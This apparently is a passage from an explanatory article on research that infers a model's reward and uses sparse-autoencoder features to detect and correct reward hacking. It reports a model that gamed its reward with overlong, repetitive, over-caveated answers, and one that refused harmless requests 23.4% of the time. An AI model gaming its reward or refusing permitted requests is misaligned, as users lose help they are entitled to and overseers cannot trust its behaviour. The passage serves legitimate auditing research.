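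They then trained the original model on each inferred reward. GPT-4 preferred the retrained model's responses to the target model's in 46–49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality. In a comparison of methods, training on the inferred reward gave a win rate of 48.1%, ordinary fine-tuning on the target model's responses gave 38.5%, and DPO, with new responses labelled as preferred to old ones, gave 49.6%. Reproducing the behaviour therefore didn't require an explicit reward, but an auditor can analyse an explicit reward separately from the policy.

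Beigi's team used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's internal activity into a limited number of features. Each feature adds to or subtracts from the inferred reward. The team looked for features whose contribution was unusually high in known examples of reward hacking. In a model that wrote excessively long answers, they found 22 such features, including ones for repetition and unnecessary caveats. The contribution of these features identified hacked responses better than the original reward or simple rules such as response length.

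The team also trained models on a corrected reward that subtracted the hacking features. One model's refusal rate then fell from 23.4% to 8.2% on harmless requests and rose from 89.8% to 91.2% on harmful ones. Changing the reward for these features changed the behaviour, which is stronger evidence that they mattered than their labels alone. But the method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of each kind of hacking, so it can't find a kind that nobody has noticed.
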